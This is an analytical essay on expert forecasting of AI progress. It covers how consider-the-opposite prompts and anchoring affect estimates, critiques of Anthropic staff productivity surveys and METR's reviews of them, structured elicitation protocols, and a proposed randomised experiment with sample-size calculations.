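The spring 2026 panel's forecast of the longest software tasks that AI would complete with 80% success gives a more recent test. The median expert expected 3.4 hours at the end of the year, and AI had almost reached that by May. In November, METR reported that public models complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, on a newer and harder set of tasks. A 50% success figure isn't directly comparable, but the panel's forecast will almost certainly turn out too low. An expert who had listed reasons why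 3.4 hours might be too short, and moved to 5 hours, would be closer to the truth if the final figure is above 4.2.

### One prompt, several kinds of error

These records show that the same prompt would have improved some forecasts and damaged others:

| Forecasts | Compared with events | Effect of asking why progress may be faster | Effect of asking why it may be slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters on AI benchmarks | Much too slow | Helps | Hurts |
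| AI experts on AI benchmarks | Too slow | Helps | Hurts |
| Company leaders on AI progress | Slightly too fast | Hurts | Helps if the shift is small |
| Most forecasters on GDP and employment | About right | Hurts | Hurts |
| Tournament participants on climate technology | Too fast | Hurts | Helps |

The size of the shift matters most for people who are only slightly wrong. Suppose a company leader predicts that something will happen within six months and it takes twelve. Considering reasons for delay makes the forecast more accurate if the new estimate is nine months, but less accurate if it is twenty.

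A neutral prompt, such as asking why an estimate may be wrong, lets each forecaster revise up or down depending on which reasons come to mind. In 2022, a superforecaster with a low estimate might have thought of reasons why AI would improve faster, or might have decided that 2.3% was too high because forecasters tend to get carried away by new technology. The first response would have improved the forecast and the second would have made it worse, and researchers can't say in advance which would be more common.

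Nearly all forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress, but that record is a poor guide to whether the next survey should ask them why AI may arrive sooner, because they have already seen it. Superforecasters expected slower progress than experts in 2022 but now give earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, in the spring survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028 and gave 2047 for AGI, while the median expert said 2030 and 2050. A survey designer who relied on the 2022 results would push superforecasters hardest towards early dates, even though their dates are now earlier than the experts'.

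### Extinction risk can't be scored

If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and if they survive, a forecast for 2100 can't be scored for more than 70 years. The midpoint rule still applies in principle, so a sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% has improved the forecast if the true chance is above 0.55%, but no evidence will settle whether it is.

The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that governments should ignore these numbers. It describes three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has ever happened, and the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species tell us little about losing control of a superintelligent machine. The second is to use a model, as astronomers do when they estimate the risk from large asteroids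 by combining a physical model with records of thousands of small impacts, but nobody has such a model for AI. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction by 2100, while a quarter of superforecasters gave less than 0.12%.

The essay explains why a good track record elsewhere can't show whose judgement to trust on rare events. Suppose one forecaster always states the true chance of an event, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. If they forecast different sets of events, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100%, each would have to make about a trillion forecasts before the perfect forecaster was 95% likely to have the better Brier score. The two differ only on the 1% of events whose true chance is below 1%. Even on those events, the cautious forecaster's expected score is worse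 by at most 0.0001, a difference that luck easily hides.

The number is so large partly because the two people are forecasting different events. If they forecast the same events, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough, about 800 of them with a true chance below 1%. That is still hundreds of times more questions than the tournament asked, and none of them would be about extinction. Skill at forecasting other rare events, such as lightning strikes, may not carry over to AI.

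The accuracy results from the 2022 tournament support the essay on this point, since the correlations between accuracy on the resolved questions and estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. But the results count against the essay's claim that if policymakers trust anyone's number, it should be trained forecasters', because domain experts usually forecast worse. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and the superforecasters did worse on AI.

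The essay also gives reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to work on it, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also give an unlimited penalty for forecasting 0% on something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of their range. The essay sets aside reasons why the estimates might be too low, because it puts the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to argue for restricting AI.

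One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, the essay can't justify confidence that restricting AI development is unnecessary, or that it would increase the risk, yet it claims both. This seems right to me. The lack of a reliable number is a reason to prefer policies that work across a wide range of risks, as the essay recommends, but it doesn't show that the risk is low enough to rule out restrictions. Another reader pointed out that the risk of AI depends on what people do about it, so a single probability mixes the danger with the response to it. An asteroid's path doesn't have this problem, because it is the same whether or not anyone plans to divert it.

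The essay doesn't claim that probabilities for unique events are meaningless, and it doesn't object to forecasting clearly defined milestones, such as benchmark scores or effects on employment. Researchers could therefore test consider-the-opposite prompts on such milestones. But they couldn't assume that a prompt that improves benchmark forecasts also improves extinction forecasts, for the same reason that a good record on one doesn't carry over to the other.

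Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say, doesn't solve the problem either. The essay warns that the tournament's published medians are now a powerful anchor, because people guessing what others will say can start from those numbers and adjust slightly. A consider-the-opposite prompt could weaken that anchor by leading a forecaster to list good reasons why the published median was wrong. If the forecaster then moved away from the median while everyone else stayed close to it, they would score worse, even if the new estimate was nearer the truth.

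## What is different about experts who work at AI companies?

Employees of AI companies know things about AI progress that outsiders don't, and they have more to gain or lose from what people believe about it. An employee who keeps giving an early date for human-level AI may be repeating the chief executive's forecast, or may have spent the past month working with a model that nobody outside the company has seen. An outside interviewer can't tell which, so a consider-the-opposite prompt could correct a bias or lead the employee to discount good evidence.

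### Private evidence and private interests

Suppose an employee and a university researcher both at first give a 20% chance that AI will do most of the company's research within two years. The employee then sees an internal model do something four times as likely if AI will reach that point as if it won't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:1, so the employee now says 50%. An interviewer could not distinguish this employee from one who says 50% because the boss does.

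The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models don't fit the view that its progress jumped once, with the Mythos model, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at its public models could argue for that view, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Employees' interests are harder to read because they pull in both directions. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress should appeal to investors. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating progress. But finding that a model can do research work also brings stricter safety requirements, so people who want to release the model have a reason to find that it can't. Anthropic's chief executive,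 Dario Amodei, has called on the industry to slow down because AI is helping to build its successors.

An AI company employee's answer could be biased in either direction, and the direction may change with the question, whereas a buyer can assume that a seller's opening price is high.

### What Anthropic asks its staff

Anthropic publishes a system card, a document describing its tests, with each major model. As models have become too capable for the tests to measure well, the opinions of Anthropic's staff have become a larger part of the evidence.

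The system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes an early version of the staff survey. Anthropic had four technical staff spend more than two hours trying the model on their own research tasks, taking notes and estimating how much more productive it made them. It also asked them whether the model could completely automate a junior machine learning researcher. Anthropic would rule this out if fewer than half said yes and the median estimated productivity gain was below 3x. None said yes. The published result didn't include the productivity estimates.

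Later surveys reported much larger gains:

| Model | Who answered | Reported gain in their own work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Fewer than 20 staff | Median 2x, mean over 3x |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 16 staff | Median 2x, mean 2.5x |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 130 staff, in a Slack poll | About 4x |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | Staff in informal Slack polls | Average 12x |

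The Opus 4.5 figures are for heavy users of the model. Hjalmar Wijk, quoted in a post by wunan, suspected the figures were inflated. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, also doubts the 4x figure, because the poll was informal and the heaviest AI users were the most likely to answer. Todd cites an estimate of about 1.6x from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

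The October polls also had a built-in anchor. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that staff voted with emoji reactions. Everyone in a Slack channel can see colleagues' earlier reactions, so the first few votes may have influenced the rest. A private form would have avoided this.

Even when staff at an AI company judge their own productivity accurately, people disagree about how much those gains speed up the company's overall progress. Research also depends on computing power, so it speeds up by less than the staff do. In April, Anthropic said that AI's effect on its overall progress was well short of a doubling, although staff reported productivity gains of about 4x. It estimated that a doubling would take a gain of about 40x, roughly ten times what it was seeing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required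 gain at around 5x and suggests that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8x.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, uses a formula in which progress grows with the labour speedup raised to the power 0.55. Under this formula, a labour speedup of only 3.5x doubles progress, so a true 4x speedup would already have been enough. An estimate of how fast Anthropic is moving can therefore change by a large factor even if no employee changes their answer.

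### Five people out of sixteen

In the Opus 4.6 survey, Anthropic asked only some of its staff to reconsider their answers. Its February 2026 Risk Report relied mainly on this survey to argue that the model could not automate the work of an entry-level researcher. METR read the questions and some non-public material about the answers, and described the survey's problems in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026).

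The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 staff chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic sent the other five direct messages to clarify what they meant. It then reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold.

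METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question when asked again. Anthropic thought this person had clearly been answering a different question. METR's more accurate summary was that, after the follow-up, 15 participants gave a chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

This applies consider-the-opposite in one direction. Only the five people who gave the more worrying answers had to reconsider them. The 11 who gave the reassuring answer had already chosen the lowest option, so the overall result could only stay the same or become more reassuring.

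Some of the 11 may also have misread the question, for example by imagining a harder threshold than Anthropic intended. If each had an independent 10% chance of giving a higher answer when asked to reconsider, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.9¹¹, or about 69%.

Following up only with people who gave one answer can still be better than not following up at all. Suppose 100 people answer, 20 of them think replacement is likely, and a tenth of each group ticks the wrong box. Then 26 people tick "likely", 18 who mean it and 8 by mistake. Talking to those 26 corrects the 8 mistakes and leaves 18, which is closer to the true figure of 20. Talking to everybody would also catch the 2 who ticked "unlikely" by mistake, giving the correct 20. But if three people also abandon a view they really held because of the conversations, the one-sided figure falls to 15, and readers couldn't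 tell from the result that this had happened.

METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, but it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, and it called the follow-up a minor issue. Still, people may find it harder to give an alarming answer to a colleague than on a form. The Würzburg students moved towards whichever side they had to argue for, even though nobody was pressing them.

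METR thought the answer options were a bigger problem. Someone who thought the chance was 0.1% and someone who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box, so even a unanimous result could not show that the chance was very low. The lowest option also gave staff 50% as a starting point, which is strangely high for a question about a serious risk.

METR thought the survey's wording might also anchor staff towards understating what the model could do. The title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's name for a stricter level of safeguards, and the questions in the key table were about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR recommended neutral wording, a larger sample, and either an option such as "Very unlikely (<1% chance)" or a free choice of percentage.

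METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because it had run its own tests of the model and because people had used the model publicly for months without any credible report of it automating a field of research. The survey was poor evidence for that conclusion, even though the conclusion was probably right.

Todd mentions that Anthropic suspected some of its later survey numbers would fall after follow-up discussion. That may be true, but the company can't know until it also discusses the low answers.

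### Developers who felt faster

METR doubts staff surveys partly because of its own randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on real tasks in their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut task time by about 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by about 20%. Tasks actually took about 20% longer with AI.

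The developers' initial expectation was about 44 percentage points from the actual result. Doing the work moved their estimate only 4 points closer, so they were still wrong by about 40 points. They may have anchored on their expectation, or enjoyed the work more and not noticed the time. Kwa thinks that inexperience with AI tools explains part of the effect, an explanation that would not apply to Anthropic's staff.

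The trial also used models that are now very old. When METR (2026) tried to measure the effect again, many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused were probably the ones AI helped most, so the measured gain was likely too low. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and couldn't reliably time people who ran several AI agents at once. It considered the results unreliable, but thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The 2025 figure is therefore a poor guide to how productive AI makes people now, but the trial still shows that people judge the effect badly.

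Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics. METR asked how much faster AI made them and how much more valuable it made their work. The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a small dataset. An employee who reports a 4x gain may be right about speed but still give a misleading idea of how much more research gets done.

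METR looked closely at the seven people who claimed a gain in value of at least 10x on two or more questions. In the two cases where it could see their public work, it was confident that they were overstating the gain. It was suspicious of two other claims. It thought a fifth person really had AI agents doing an impressive amount, though this was more a gain in output than in value. It had too little information about the last two.

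METR's own staff gave the lowest answers. They may have lowered their estimates because they knew about the 2025 trial. METR leans towards thinking that this made their estimates more accurate, but it also considers it possible that they gave the trial too much weight or that they do different work. If knowing about the trial did make them more accurate, then knowing about a measured error in one's own field works better than the general warnings that failed in anchoring experiments. If they gave the trial too much weight, they have anchored on it instead.

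### How fast is Anthropic moving?

METR's November 2026 estimate, which led the AI Futures Project to bring its forecasts forward, also depends on judgement. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes 11 weeks of work between August and October. METR reviewed internal performance data for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and staff survey results, and it interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

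Its main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they had risen since March 2024:

| Basis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of the index | 1.9x (confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including other companies' models | 1.4x |
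| Judgement of most of the METR team | About 2x (1.3x or 3x would not be surprising) |

Most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. Anthropic also had a slow period before late 2025, which may make the later rise look larger. The benchmarks mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so the estimate may not apply to open-ended research.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, but it was less sure how much came from AI. Its figure of about 80% was a subjective estimate. Other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that the team now tried many ideas it would once have skipped because each took a day or two to set up. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

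These employees had far better access to the relevant facts than any outsider, and they still disagreed. So although private evidence can explain why insiders as a group differ from outsiders, it doesn't make any one insider's estimate reliable.

METR treated the 12x figure from the Slack polls as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, finds that it fits quite well with a doubling of overall progress. Progress comes from both software improvements and computing power for training, so doubling its overall pace would require finding software improvements two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in finding them, the labour speedup has to be the square of that, or 4x to 9x. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so the speedup needed by now might be about 10x, though Cotra calls this very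 uncertain.

Under Kwa's formula, however, a labour speedup of 12x would make overall progress 12^0.55, or about 3.9, times as fast, which is above the high end of METR's range. Either the staff overstated their gains or the formula is wrong. If an outsider finds that the poll fits the estimate, that is partly because of the assumptions they chose.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could say where a redaction mattered, but not what it removed. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, much as METR has to trust the staff it interviewed. Few readers will see the report's ranges. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) described Anthropic as developing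 its systems "around twice as quickly" as a year earlier, and that one number could anchor forecasts for years.

The threshold in Anthropic's policy is also a factor of two, which is awkward because the company's estimate was so close to it. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speedup from AI as significant but short of a doubling. According to Brinsa, a private version of the report gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

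Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with that estimate, but a reader would not have guessed from it how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risks were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold.

### Bias or better information

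Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect slower progress than AI company leaders do. Their median forecast for artificial general intelligence is 2050, while Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's forecast for broadly similar systems is 2026 or 2027. The definitions differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of more than 20 years.

On one reading, the leaders are biased. They raise money on the promise of rapid progress, and their staff joined partly because they believed in it. Staff hear the leaders' predicted dates every day and report large gains in polls where they can see each other's votes. When METR has been able to check such reports, it has mostly found them too high. Some of this error may spread to outside forecasts. Lifland and colleagues extrapolated the staff's self-reported gains as one of several ways to forecast a superhuman AI researcher, and got mid-2028, but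 warned that the self-reports might be too optimistic. Employees will presumably read that forecast and may take it as outside confirmation of their own view.

The other reading is that the leaders know more. Their recent forecasts have been only slightly too early, while the experts' have been too late. Mowshowitz argues that the METR report should not have surprised anyone, because people inside the companies had been saying the same thing loudly for months. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5x, which was closer to METR's figure. METR's team had not expected much acceleration either, so it was not trying to confirm a speedup. But METR worked from Anthropic's data, so its agreement with Anthropic is less independent than it looks.

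An employee may have seen real evidence of faster progress and still exaggerate its size. If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, the polls would overstate the gain but still show the right trend, so a rise from 2x in February to 12x in October would mean a sixfold increase. But Kwa suggests that the exaggeration may grow along with the real gain, because people may spend more time producing things that are fun to make but worth little as AI becomes able to do more.

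A consider-the-opposite prompt would help on the first reading and hurt on the second. Another problem is that company staff can't write down their best reasons for an outsider. Anthropic redacted most of METR's strongest evidence even after inviting METR in, and an employee filling in a survey has to be at least as careful. An employee asked for two reasons why 2028 may be too early can draw on public arguments about slow adoption or the shortage of computing power, but the reasons for keeping 2028 may be test results that the employee can't mention. If writing a reason down gives it more weight, the prompt will move company experts' forecasts towards what outsiders already believe, whether or not the outsiders are right.

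## How could the prompt be used and tested with AI experts?

Outsiders can't fully check company staff's reasons, and the same is true of the specialists whose estimates health planners, food safety regulators and ecologists depend on. Statisticians have developed protocols for collecting these estimates with as little bias as possible. Some steps in the protocols resemble consider-the-opposite. Others keep experts from seeing anchors, which is easier than weakening the anchors' effect afterwards.

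### What the protocols do about anchors

O'Hagan (2019), in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, describes a July 2014 use of the Sheffield protocol in which five experts forecast long-term illness among British people aged 85 and over in 2035. Each expert first privately wrote down a lower and an upper bound, set wide enough that a true value outside them would be very surprising. In this protocol, facilitators then tell experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside their range. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range.

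This is close to a consider-the-opposite prompt for a range instead of a single number. Experts give their median, the value they think the truth is equally likely to fall above or below, only afterward. They supply every number themselves, and the two bounds should pull the median in opposite directions.

The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) can be run by email or in person. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, recommend asking for the lowest plausible value, then the highest, then the best guess, because this order makes people think about evidence for extreme values before settling on a figure. Experts then discuss one another's anonymous answers, and the facilitator asks what could make the true value high or low, which is a two-sided consider-the-opposite prompt. Afterwards, each expert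 makes a second private estimate.

In Cooke's classical method, experts answer some questions whose answers the organisers already know, and those who do well get more weight in the group's forecast.

| | Sheffield | IDEA | Cooke |
|---|---|---|---|
| First numbers | Lowest and highest plausible values | Lowest and highest plausible values | Usually a median and a 95% range |
| Private first estimate | Yes | Yes | Yes |
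| Reasons on both sides | In group discussion | In discussion between the two estimates | No discussion |
| Test questions with known answers | For practice | Optional | Yes, and they set the weights |
| Final answer | What the group thinks an impartial observer would believe | Average of the second estimates | Weighted average |

Sheffield facilitators avoid asking individuals for the probability that a quantity exceeds a given value, because that value can act as an anchor. O'Hagan tested this by asking people taking his courses for the probability that more than 8 million people in England and Wales had called themselves Muslim in the 2011 census, and the probability that more than 2 million had. He randomised which question came first, with about 90 people answering in each order. Those who saw 8 million first gave higher probabilities to both questions.

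The result is relevant to AI surveys that list years and ask for probabilities. In the Toronto study, a dollar figure barely changed answers given as percentages, which suggested that listing years would do little harm. O'Hagan's exercise suggests that it can do some harm, at least on a subject people know little about.

### Do these steps help?

Nobody knows which protocol is the most accurate. O'Hagan says a proper comparison would need many real experts, assigned at random to different protocols, answering many questions whose answers later became known. The best evidence on whole protocols comes from Cooke's method, where weighting experts by their test scores works better than weighting them equally. But those analyses check the weights against other test questions, not against the quantities the experts were brought in to estimate.

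Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, found that the group average almost always beat individuals, and that the second round improved both. In an example from the practical guide, discussion improved a group's estimate of the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one expert first gave 0.5 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After discussion, three experts revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, nearer the true figure of 0.14.

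Most of that gain probably came from one person correcting a wild answer, rather than from everyone thinking harder. A second round may therefore help AI surveys mainly by catching people who misread the question. The guide cites a 2010 study in which experts gave less overconfident ranges when they stated their own confidence in each range than when the organisers set the confidence level.

The full protocols would be hard to use with large numbers of AI researchers. The 2014 workshop took a day, and the experts spent the morning on training and reviewing evidence. O'Hagan also advises against inviting people who hold their opinions too firmly, since they make agreement difficult, and suggests that they send in written judgements instead. Many AI experts would fit that description, so a written procedure that each person completes alone would suit them better.

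### A procedure for people who already have an estimate

A survey could borrow the cheapest steps and add a two-sided prompt:

1. Ask privately for the estimate the person already holds, how long they have held it and how often they have stated it to others.
2. Show no numbers apart from those the question can't do without.
3. Ask for two reasons why the true date could be earlier and two why it could be later, with half of the respondents starting on each side.
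4. Ask for the earliest and latest plausible dates, then for a second estimate, and say that repeating the first one is fine.
5. Keep both estimates.

Step 1 departs from the protocols, in which experts give the range first so that a best guess can't anchor it. An AI researcher who has said 2035 for years is already anchored to that date, so writing it down does little harm. People who say they have no estimate should start with the range. Writing a number down could still make some people reluctant to change it, which is one reason for the order of step 4.

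The Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows why step 2 is needed. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked what share of American work hours generative AI would assist by 2030, and told panellists that the current figure was 2%. The median expert said 18%. A later version of the paper that supplied the 2% figure gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Panellists may therefore have started from about half the right figure, and we don't know how much this lowered their forecasts.

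Leaving out the baseline altogether would waste good information. The IDEA guide suggests withholding background figures until after the first estimate, so that people begin with their own reasoning. A survey that does this should show the figures to everyone at the same point.

Step 3 has the weakest support. Nagtegaal and colleagues told people which way to argue because they read earlier research as showing that this works better than asking for reasons in general. In Koriat and colleagues' experiments, listing one reason on each side gave no reliable improvement, though an exhaustive list did. The two-sided version may therefore weaken an anchor less than the one-sided version that worked on car experts and public-sector workers, but it has the advantage of not telling respondents which way to move.

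Long lists of reasons can backfire, but the two reasons a side in step 3 should be few enough to avoid this, though nobody seems to have tested four in total. Separate boxes would stop people from writing a contrary reason that merely qualifies the supporting one. The survey should ask how the date could *plausibly* be different, since explaining a victory they thought absurd didn't help the baseball fans. It should not ask respondents whether their first answer was too high or too low, because having to choose made second guesses worse in Gaertig and Simmons's studies.

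Company staff may also need a box to tick if they have a reason they aren't allowed to describe. They would still have to think of the reason, and they would give it some weight in their second estimate even though nobody else could read it.

When the survey closes, researchers can't know which estimate is closer to the truth, so keeping both guards against a bad second one. They can also average the two. If a survey published only the second, readers couldn't tell how much the prompt had changed people's estimates.

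### Sample wordings

For a timeline, the survey could ask:

> By what year is there a 50% chance that unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers? If you think this will probably never happen, say so. Give two reasons why it could happen earlier than you said, and two reasons why it could happen later or never. What are the earliest and latest years you find plausible? What is your best estimate now? You can give the same answer as before.

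For a risk, it could ask:

> What is the probability that, by the end of 2100, AI will cause the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period? Answer as a percentage, with as many decimal places as you like, or as "1 in X".
>
> Give two reasons why the true probability could plausibly be higher than you said, and two why it could plausibly be lower.
>
> What are the lowest and highest probabilities you find plausible? What is your best estimate now? It is fine to give the same answer as before.

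The risk question asks for a probability directly. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post about the panel question that many people misread, also recommends asking for a probability directly, along with separate questions that researchers can score.

The two-sided prompt is less neutral for risks than for dates. An estimate of 0.1% can fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point but can rise much further, so thinking equally about both sides could still raise the average. Researchers should compare answers as ratios, so that doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% counts the same as halving from 0.1% to 0.05%. They should also avoid averaging a sceptic's two answers as plain percentages, because the larger answer would mostly determine the result.

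The wording to avoid looks like this:

> Forecasters have often underestimated AI. Give two reasons why human-level AI could arrive before 2047.

This prompt gives people a number, tells them which way they are probably wrong, and then has them argue for moving that way. If the average date moved earlier, researchers couldn't tell whether the reasons, the 2047 date or the first sentence had caused the change. A one-sided prompt makes sense only when the organisers know which way a number is biasing people's estimates, such as when they have just shown someone a figure that turned out to be too low.

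### The missing experiment

The experiment described here is a proposal, because nobody seems to have run one like it on AI experts.

Researchers would randomly assign AI experts to three groups. Everyone would give a first estimate, write something and give a second estimate:

- The comparison group would explain its first estimate in the ordinary way, with no request for contrary reasons.
- The two-sided group would give two reasons on each side.
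- The one-sided group would give two reasons on one side only, with a coin toss deciding which side for each person.

The comparison group has to answer twice because asking twice may improve accuracy by itself. It also has to write something, because writing takes time and may make people feel accountable. The writing requires no extra work from the Institute's panel, whose members already explain their forecasts. They spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and write an average of 92 words per explanation, according to Murphy and colleagues.

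The coin toss in the one-sided group makes it possible to measure how much the direction of the question changes people's forecasts. The two halves would have the same evidence on average, so if those who argued for faster progress ended up with higher forecasts than those who argued for slower progress, the difference would come from the direction of the question. The Würzburg students' results suggest that this difference could be large.

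The questions would need to resolve within a year, and the panel has asked several of this kind. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming. AI performance exceeded most forecasters' near-term expectations.

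The questions should cover not only benchmarks but also adoption, prices, employment and other subjects where forecasters have been about right or too optimistic. If they covered only benchmarks, anything that nudged people to predict higher scores would seem to reduce bias in a year of fast progress. Running the experiment in several different years would also help, because a single surprise can decide a whole set of AI questions.

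Ten questions per person would be reasonable. The IDEA guide recommends no more than 15 to 20 in a day, and Koriat and colleagues' volunteers took about three minutes on each question when they listed reasons on both sides. Every group should get the same question wording, because wording alone can shift forecast AI timelines by more than a decade.

Before giving the prompt, researchers would record how firm each expert's view was by asking whether they had an estimate before the survey, how long they had held it and how often they had stated it. Asking only how confident they feel isn't enough, because someone can feel confident about a number they made up a minute ago. Researchers would need these measures for each question, since an expert who has given 2035 as the date for human-level AI in dozens of talks may never have thought about a programming benchmark.

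The main weakness of the design is that people are least likely to have settled views on questions that resolve soon, and the questions on which their views are firmest can't be scored for years. Adding the timeline and risk questions at the end would show whether the prompt changes those answers, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

The panel could also run a simpler test alongside this one, showing a baseline figure on some questions to only a random half of its members. The gap between the two halves' forecasts would give the first direct evidence of how strongly a supplied number moves AI experts.

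### How many people it would take

The standard formula for the number of people needed in each group is:

n ≈ 15.7 ÷ d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 15.7 comes from two conventions: an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. Halving the effect quadruples the number of people. The four effects among the public-sector workers give a range of plausible sizes:

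| Effect | d | People per group | Total for three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings after the low anchor | 0.23 | 297 | 891 |
| Reply times after the high anchor | 0.26 | 233 | 699 |
| Reply times after the low anchor | 0.43 | 85 | 255 |
| Ratings after the high anchor | 0.76 | 28 | 84 |

Nagtegaal and colleagues planned for 282 people per group, which was enough to detect a smaller effect of 0.21 because they tested for movement in one direction only. A two-sided prompt has no expected direction, so it needs a stricter test for movement in both directions.

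The Forecasting Research Institute's panel has 339 experts, or 113 per group if everyone took part, but in practice fewer do. The Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) had answers from 277 experts, or about 92 per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.41. The panel could therefore detect one of the two middle effects in the table but not the other. Its 57 industry professionals would make groups of 19, too few to detect effects much smaller than 0.9.

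Surveys of conference authors are much larger. The 2,778 people who answered in autumn 2023 could be split into three groups of 926, enough to detect an effect of 0.13, though they may put less effort into a one-off survey than paid panellists do. Company staff are harder to reach, but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited people from the organisations behind frontier models for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

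Adjusting for people's first estimates can greatly reduce the group sizes needed. If their first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, this removes 64% of the variation in the second, and the group size for d = 0.23 falls from 297 to about 107. The panel could just about reach that if nearly everyone answered. The 0.8 is a guess, but firm views should make the correlation high.

Testing whether the prompt has less effect on people with firm views takes many more participants. Suppose the prompt moves people with loose views by 0.43 and people with firm views by nothing. Researchers would have to estimate the effect separately in each half of the sample and subtract one estimate from the other, so the difference would include the random error in both. They would need about 340 people in each group instead of 85. If the effect on people with firm views were half as large instead of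 zero, the difference to detect would be 0.215, and they would need about 1,360 per group. The prompt and comparison groups alone would then require roughly 2,700 people, nearly everyone who answered the 2023 survey.

A small study that found no difference between firm and loose views would therefore be weak evidence that none exists. The panel would do better to test the prompt's overall effect first and leave that comparison to an author survey.

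### A yardstick from forecasting tournaments

The group sizes above are for detecting whether the prompt changes answers. Testing whether it makes them more accurate is a separate problem, and the best guide is a training programme that researchers tested on real forecasts. The Good Judgment Project, a university team, competed in forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored between 2011 and 2015. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that the project gave randomly chosen volunteers less than an hour of training each year, then scored them on questions about politics and economics.

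| Year | Average Brier score without training | With training | Improvement | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% | 0.46 |
| 1, scenario training | 0.42 | 0.38 | 11% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% | 0.28 |

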